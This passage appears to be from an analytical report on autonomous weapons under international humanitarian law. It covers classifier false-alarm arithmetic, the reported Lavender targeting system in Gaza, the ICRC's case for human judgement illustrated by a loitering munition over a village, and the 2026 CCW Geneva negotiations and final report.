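|---|---|---|
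| People in the district | 20 | 980 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 19 | 49 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 931 |

The classifier flags 68 people, but only 19 of them, about 28%, are participants. It flags 95% of participants and 5% of civilians, but civilians in the district outnumber participants 49 to 1.

Suppose a commander wants 90% of the flagged people to be participants, and the classifier still finds 19 of the 20 participants. It can then wrongly flag only about two of the 980 civilians, so the rate of false alarms would have to fall from one civilian in 20 to about one in 460. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would usually also cause the classifier to miss more participants.

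The example also shows that calibration can fail even when the sensors work properly. If engineers test the same classifier on recordings in which half the people are participants, 95% of the people it flags are participants, so they might reasonably conclude that anyone it flags is 95% likely to be one. In the district, the probability is 28%, with the same cameras and software. Correcting for this requires an estimate of how many local people are fighting, which the army often does not know in an insurgency.

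Even if a system raised no false alarms during testing, it would need to be tested on about 1,500 independent civilian cases to establish with 95% confidence that its true false-alarm rate was below the 0.2% standard. Those cases would have to resemble the ones it would encounter where the army meant to use it.

The table also assumes that the system assesses each person once, but a munition that circles for hours may assess the same people many times. If it assessed everyone 50 times, with a 0.2% chance of a false alarm each time and independent errors, it would wrongly flag nearly 10% of the civilians at least once. In practice the errors would probably be correlated, because whatever confused the system the first time would often still be there. Fewer civilians would then be wrongly flagged, but the same ones would be flagged repeatedly, so a second assessment by the same system would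 be a poor check on the first.

None of this shows that soldiers would do better, since participants are just as rare among the people they watch.

### Lavender

The best-known reported use of numerical scores to select people as targets involves software that advised humans. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew-language partner *Local Call* published an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a system called Lavender, which gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. They said that at its peak the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

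The sources said the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system was right about 90% of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male. Another said the number of targets kept changing because it depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. Under a broader definition, the system began to pick out police officers and civil defence workers.

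The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

In September 2024, Human Rights Watch concluded that Lavender and several other Israeli digital tools appeared to rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, in ways that could breach the rules on distinction and precautions. It also objected to using scores like Lavender's to decide whom to attack, because machine learning can find people who resemble suspected militants without establishing that they are militants.

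Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because people decided whether to strike and other weapons carried out the attacks. But if the officers' account is accurate, the army had to choose a threshold just as the designers of an autonomous weapon would, and a 20-second human approval of each strike did little to correct the system's mistakes.

If the 90% figure had held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been marked by mistake. The sample could not show whether it did, especially after the army changed the threshold for marking people. The check also reportedly measured affiliation with militant groups, a looser criterion than the continuous combat function the Guidance requires. Even a perfectly accurate list of affiliates could include recruiters and financiers, whom the Guidance generally protects.

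## Who must make the judgement, and when

The ICRC's second argument is about what the person who activates the weapon can know at the time. It would apply even if a machine could recognise direct participation as well as an experienced soldier.

### Judging every strike in advance

IHL binds people, and states and armed groups act only through people, so the ICRC reasons that whoever plans, decides on or carries out an attack must determine whether it is lawful and remains accountable for that decision. A commander may leave technical tasks to a machine, but in the ICRC's view a human must decide whether the target is lawful and whether the machine's processing is good enough for the attack to comply with the law.

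The user of an autonomous weapon does not know who will trigger a strike, or when, whereas someone who fires a rifle normally chooses the target. The ICRC concludes that users must therefore make the legal assessment beforehand and be satisfied that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, whoever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active.

Lawyers disagree about when such an attack begins. The ICRC counts each strike as an attack that starts at activation, and points out that a landmine treaty applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment a mine is laid. Others might say the attack starts only when the weapon selects someone. This view would not obviously help those who defend the weapon's use, because the rules would then apply when no human was making the assessment.

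A commander doesn't know in advance whom a patrol or an autonomous weapon will shoot. On a patrol, the law also binds the soldiers, and one of them will look at the person before firing. If a weapon replaces the patrol, the commander's assessment may be the last one any human makes.

### Four hours over a village

Suppose insurgents are firing from a ditch at the edge of a village. At noon an officer activates a weapon that will circle overhead until 4 p.m. and strike anyone who carries a heavy load towards the ditch. A farmer from the village, whose field lies beside the ditch, helps the insurgents for twenty minutes that afternoon.

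| Time | What the farmer does | Is he a lawful target? | Does he match the profile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:40 | Carries seed to his field | No | Yes |
| 1:30 to 1:40 | Carries ammunition to the fighters in the ditch | Yes | Yes |
| 1:40 to 1:50 | Walks home empty-handed | Yes, until he has separated from the operation | No |
| 3:15 | Carries water to his field | No | Yes |

The farmer loses his protection for 20 of the 240 minutes. He matches the profile on three journeys, but only one is direct participation.

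At noon none of this has happened. To know that a strike on him would be lawful, the officer would have to know that he was going to help the insurgents, when he would set out and when he would finish, what would be in his sack, and that the ammunition was for the fighters in the ditch, not for a distant storehouse. She would need to know as much about everyone else who might carry something along that path before 4 p.m.

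If the farmer had done this several times before, the broad reading of the "for such time" rule might make him a lawful target all afternoon. Timing would then not be a problem in his case, but the officer would still have to think about his neighbours.

If the weapon can reliably tell ammunition from seed, the officer can predict, without knowing anything about the farmer, that it will strike only people taking ammunition to the ditch. That makes her judgement at noon much more reasonable, which suggests that the second argument depends partly on what the machine can do. The argument is fully independent of machine capability only if a human must personally decide that each target is lawful.

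Israel rejects that requirement. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the Geneva talks, its delegate argued that IHL does not require a human determination for each use, and that the Group's text should focus on the legal outcome instead of the process. Additional Protocol I does not settle the matter. Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify their targets, but it does not specify how much of the verification a machine may do.

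Even with the better sensor, the officer must still consider the harm a strike would do to nearby civilians, and at noon she can't know whether the farmer's daughter will be walking beside him at 1:35.

### Reasonable foresight

The law does not require the officer to predict the future perfectly. Singapore made this point in the same debate, describing the legal standard as prospective. The United Kingdom noted that Article 57 refers to expected effects and anticipated military advantage. The United States wanted the text to refer to good faith and to the information reasonably available at the time.

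The ICRC accepts this standard, and its own test covers only changes that are reasonably foreseeable and relevant. An officer who activates a weapon over a remote ridge and kills a shepherd whom nobody could have expected there has not necessarily broken the law. But any reasonable officer would expect farmers to carry things to their fields. She can foresee that the weapon may strike someone the law protects without knowing which farmer will be carrying something, or when.

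### Limits on time, area and targets

The officer could instead narrow the conditions in which the weapon operates. If an informant tells her that the delivery will take place between 1 p.m. and 2 p.m., she can activate the weapon for that hour alone, and the farmer will be a lawful target for a third of the time it is active instead of a twelfth. She can also confine it to the last stretch of path and allow it only one strike before it needs fresh authorisation. Norway called such a cap a very practical way to keep the results in line with what the commander intended.

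None of these limits removes the risk to a neighbour who uses the path during that hour. The officer could remove most of that risk by watching a live video feed and sending the weapon after the farmer only once she saw him collect the ammunition. But she would then have chosen the target herself, so the weapon would no longer be autonomous in the sense that worries the ICRC.

The Group had to make a similar distinction when it described the weapons it was discussing. According to a later United Nations transcript, the Chair recorded an understanding that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular enemy formation. The Group's description still covers a weapon if those people give it only a category of targets and the weapon determines which members to engage.

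When autonomous weapons are used against objects, the ICRC would restrict them to objects that are military by nature and limit the time, area and scale of their use. An enemy warship at noon will still be an enemy warship at 4 p.m., and a weapon that recognises the sonar signature, shape and direction of a type of military submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship. The ICRC would not allow autonomous weapons to attack a civilian bus that is temporarily carrying troops, because the bus may have returned to civilian use before the strike. The farmer is more like the bus, because he too may have stopped taking part in hostilities by then.

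Enemy soldiers are more like the warship, since they are normally lawful targets all day, but their status can also change within seconds. A soldier who puts down a weapon and raises his hands may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder a weapon and fire. States also disagree about what a white flag means. Some, including Belgium and France, regard it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a request to negotiate.

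The ICRC adds that using weapons that cannot recognise that a person is surrendering or wounded may amount to denying quarter, especially if the weapons are used in swarms. Denying quarter means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

For these reasons the ICRC thinks that limits will rarely be enough when the targets are people. A state could try to describe an exception, such as a ten-minute activation against a trench that is firing on its troops. The state would still have to explain what the weapon would do if someone in the trench were wounded during those ten minutes.

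### Control without constant supervision

Several states insist that human judgement does not require a person to control the weapon throughout. On 4 September 2026, a few hours before the Group was due to adopt its report, Türkiye stated for the record that it understood the references to control and human judgement as neither creating a new legal standard nor requiring "constant direct human control".

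The ICRC agrees that control need not be constant. Its delegate told the Group that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Sri Lanka was stricter and opposed wording that would let people exercise control "indirectly". It saw this wording as a loophole for attacks without real-time supervision, though it accepted that real operations posed practical difficulties.

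The more important dispute for the officer is whether her determination at noon is enough. The Chair proposed a sentence that would have allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the use would comply with IHL. Norway objected that a determination before activation is sometimes enough but not always, because the duty to take constant care to spare civilians requires reassessment when circumstances change. Pakistan worried that a state could satisfy the paragraph by making the determination in good faith, regardless of whether it could restrain the weapon afterwards.

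Suppose a funeral procession sets out along the farmer's path at 2 p.m. In Norway's view, the officer must be able to act on that news if the law requires her to reassess. Ireland had proposed that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, and that an autonomous weapon's onboard intelligence could abort an attack later than a human could.

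Singapore's example is convincing for incoming missiles, but it does not apply to a weapon that circles above a village for four hours, when there is plenty of time to reassess. Finland's suggestion may well save lives, but it also leaves the final judgement to the machine, so it works only if the machine can recognise who is protected.

The ICRC's argument is somewhat weaker if the officer can watch the weapon and cancel each strike, because she then does not have to make every judgement at noon. But she would have to notice each mistake before the weapon struck, which she could not do if the enemy jammed the link.

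### The American and Russian positions

US policy since 2012 has required autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani explain that the appropriate level varies with the system and the mission. A defensive system that shoots down drones may need less human input at the time than a loitering munition in a city. The United States argues that IHL already requires human judgement where it matters, and that a fixed standard of control would put its forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignored it. At the Group's session in March 2026, the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

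According to the United Nations transcript, the United States was more specific in the final session. It said the rules on attacks always require a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. Ireland and others were concerned that a long time might pass between the human judgement and the strike. In reply, the United States proposed measures to monitor the weapon and to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, but only "to the extent feasible".

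That qualification matters in the village because the officer might lose contact with the weapon at 12:30. She could then have done everything feasible, and the weapon would still be searching for people with heavy loads at 3:15. In that case, the American wording would protect the farmer only if the officer's assessment at noon had been good enough to rule out or restrict the attack.

Russia leaves even more to individual states. In September it told the committee preparing the treaty's Review Conference that human control was important for compliance with IHL, but each state should decide its form and methods. It saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and it argued that these weapons had big humanitarian advantages.

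### What the Geneva drafts required

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, including one on blinding lasers. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that states agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons there. In 2019 the Group of Governmental Experts affirmed that human judgement was essential to ensure that any use of these weapons complied with international law. In 2023 states instructed the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. The group had to do this by consensus, so any of the 128 member states could block a text.

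The *Rolling text* (2025), the 18 December draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the use and effects of these weapons within the law. Its measures included a human assessment of legal obligations; limits on targets, duration, area and the number of engagements; and a way to deactivate the weapon in time.

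The draft mentioned neither direct participation nor doubt about a person's status. It prohibited making individual civilians the object of an attack, but omitted the usual exception for those who take a direct part in hostilities. Read literally, the prohibition would have protected the farmer even while he was carrying ammunition. The drafters probably did not intend such a large change, since the text otherwise relied on existing IHL, which contains the exception.

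Another provision, which would have mattered more, recommended that states restrict the use of these weapons to "military objects". That is not a standard term of IHL, but it is hard to read as including people. A state that followed the recommendation would not have needed an autonomous weapon to recognise direct participation.

The draft report that the Chair circulated on 7 July 2026 no longer contained the restriction. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published in August, the ICRC asked for its return as a limit to "military objectives by nature". The ICRC also proposed a ban on developing or using weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine. A second part of the ban would have covered any weapon whose target profile represents people.

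The ICRC acknowledged that some of the rules it wanted would go beyond existing IHL, so it does not need to prove that every attack on a person with an autonomous weapon is already unlawful. It also argued that if armies developed such weapons, police forces might use them, and criminals and terrorists might acquire them.

In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the Group on 1 September, Human Rights Watch also called for the prohibitions to cover weapons that target people. It was willing to leave this to later negotiations so that the Group could adopt the draft.

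Direct participation rarely came up by name in the talks. The ICRC's position paper, written to support them, discusses both direct participation and the presumption of civilian status. But 26 speakers in a row, from Greece to Australia, mentioned neither in the final session's debate on human control. Sri Lanka came closest, arguing that machines cannot do the reasoning needed to distinguish combatants from civilians or to identify surrender.

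This omission does not remove anyone's protection, because a text that requires compliance with the principle of distinction also requires compliance with the rules on direct participation and doubt, even if it does not name them. However, it leaves each state to apply its own reading of those rules, including the broad one.

### The final report and the Review Conference

During the last week, delegates changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement" over Pakistan's objection. Israel supported the change because the older phrase could suggest continuous human control of the weapon. Pakistan argued that if the word "human" no longer applied to control, readers might conclude that a machine could control itself.

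The Group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. According to the Chair's summary, the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", and describes measures for exercising them. The quoted phrase is close to one the United States had proposed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report also restricts systems that cannot comply with the law. Neither account mentions a ban on weapons that target people, or any provision on direct participation or doubt.

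Human Rights Watch blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The final version dropped references to ethical considerations and to the weapons' design and development. It also dropped the terms predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Those terms matter to the officer because she can judge strikes in advance only if she can predict what the weapon will do. The Chair said the report still requires the weapons' use and anticipated effects to be capable of being understood, which preserves part of the idea.

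By then 76 states supported negotiating a binding treaty, including 70 of the CCW's members. Austria wanted the Review Conference to start those negotiations and warned that another mandate for discussion would solve nothing. Russia wanted the Group to remain a forum for discussion, and Türkiye said the Group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

In its report, the Group recommended that the Review Conference consider and endorse the set of elements and decide by consensus how the Group's work should continue. States had scheduled the conference for 16 to 20 November 2026. The Group had formulated the elements without prejudging the nature of any instrument, so its report did not settle whether the rules would be legally binding.
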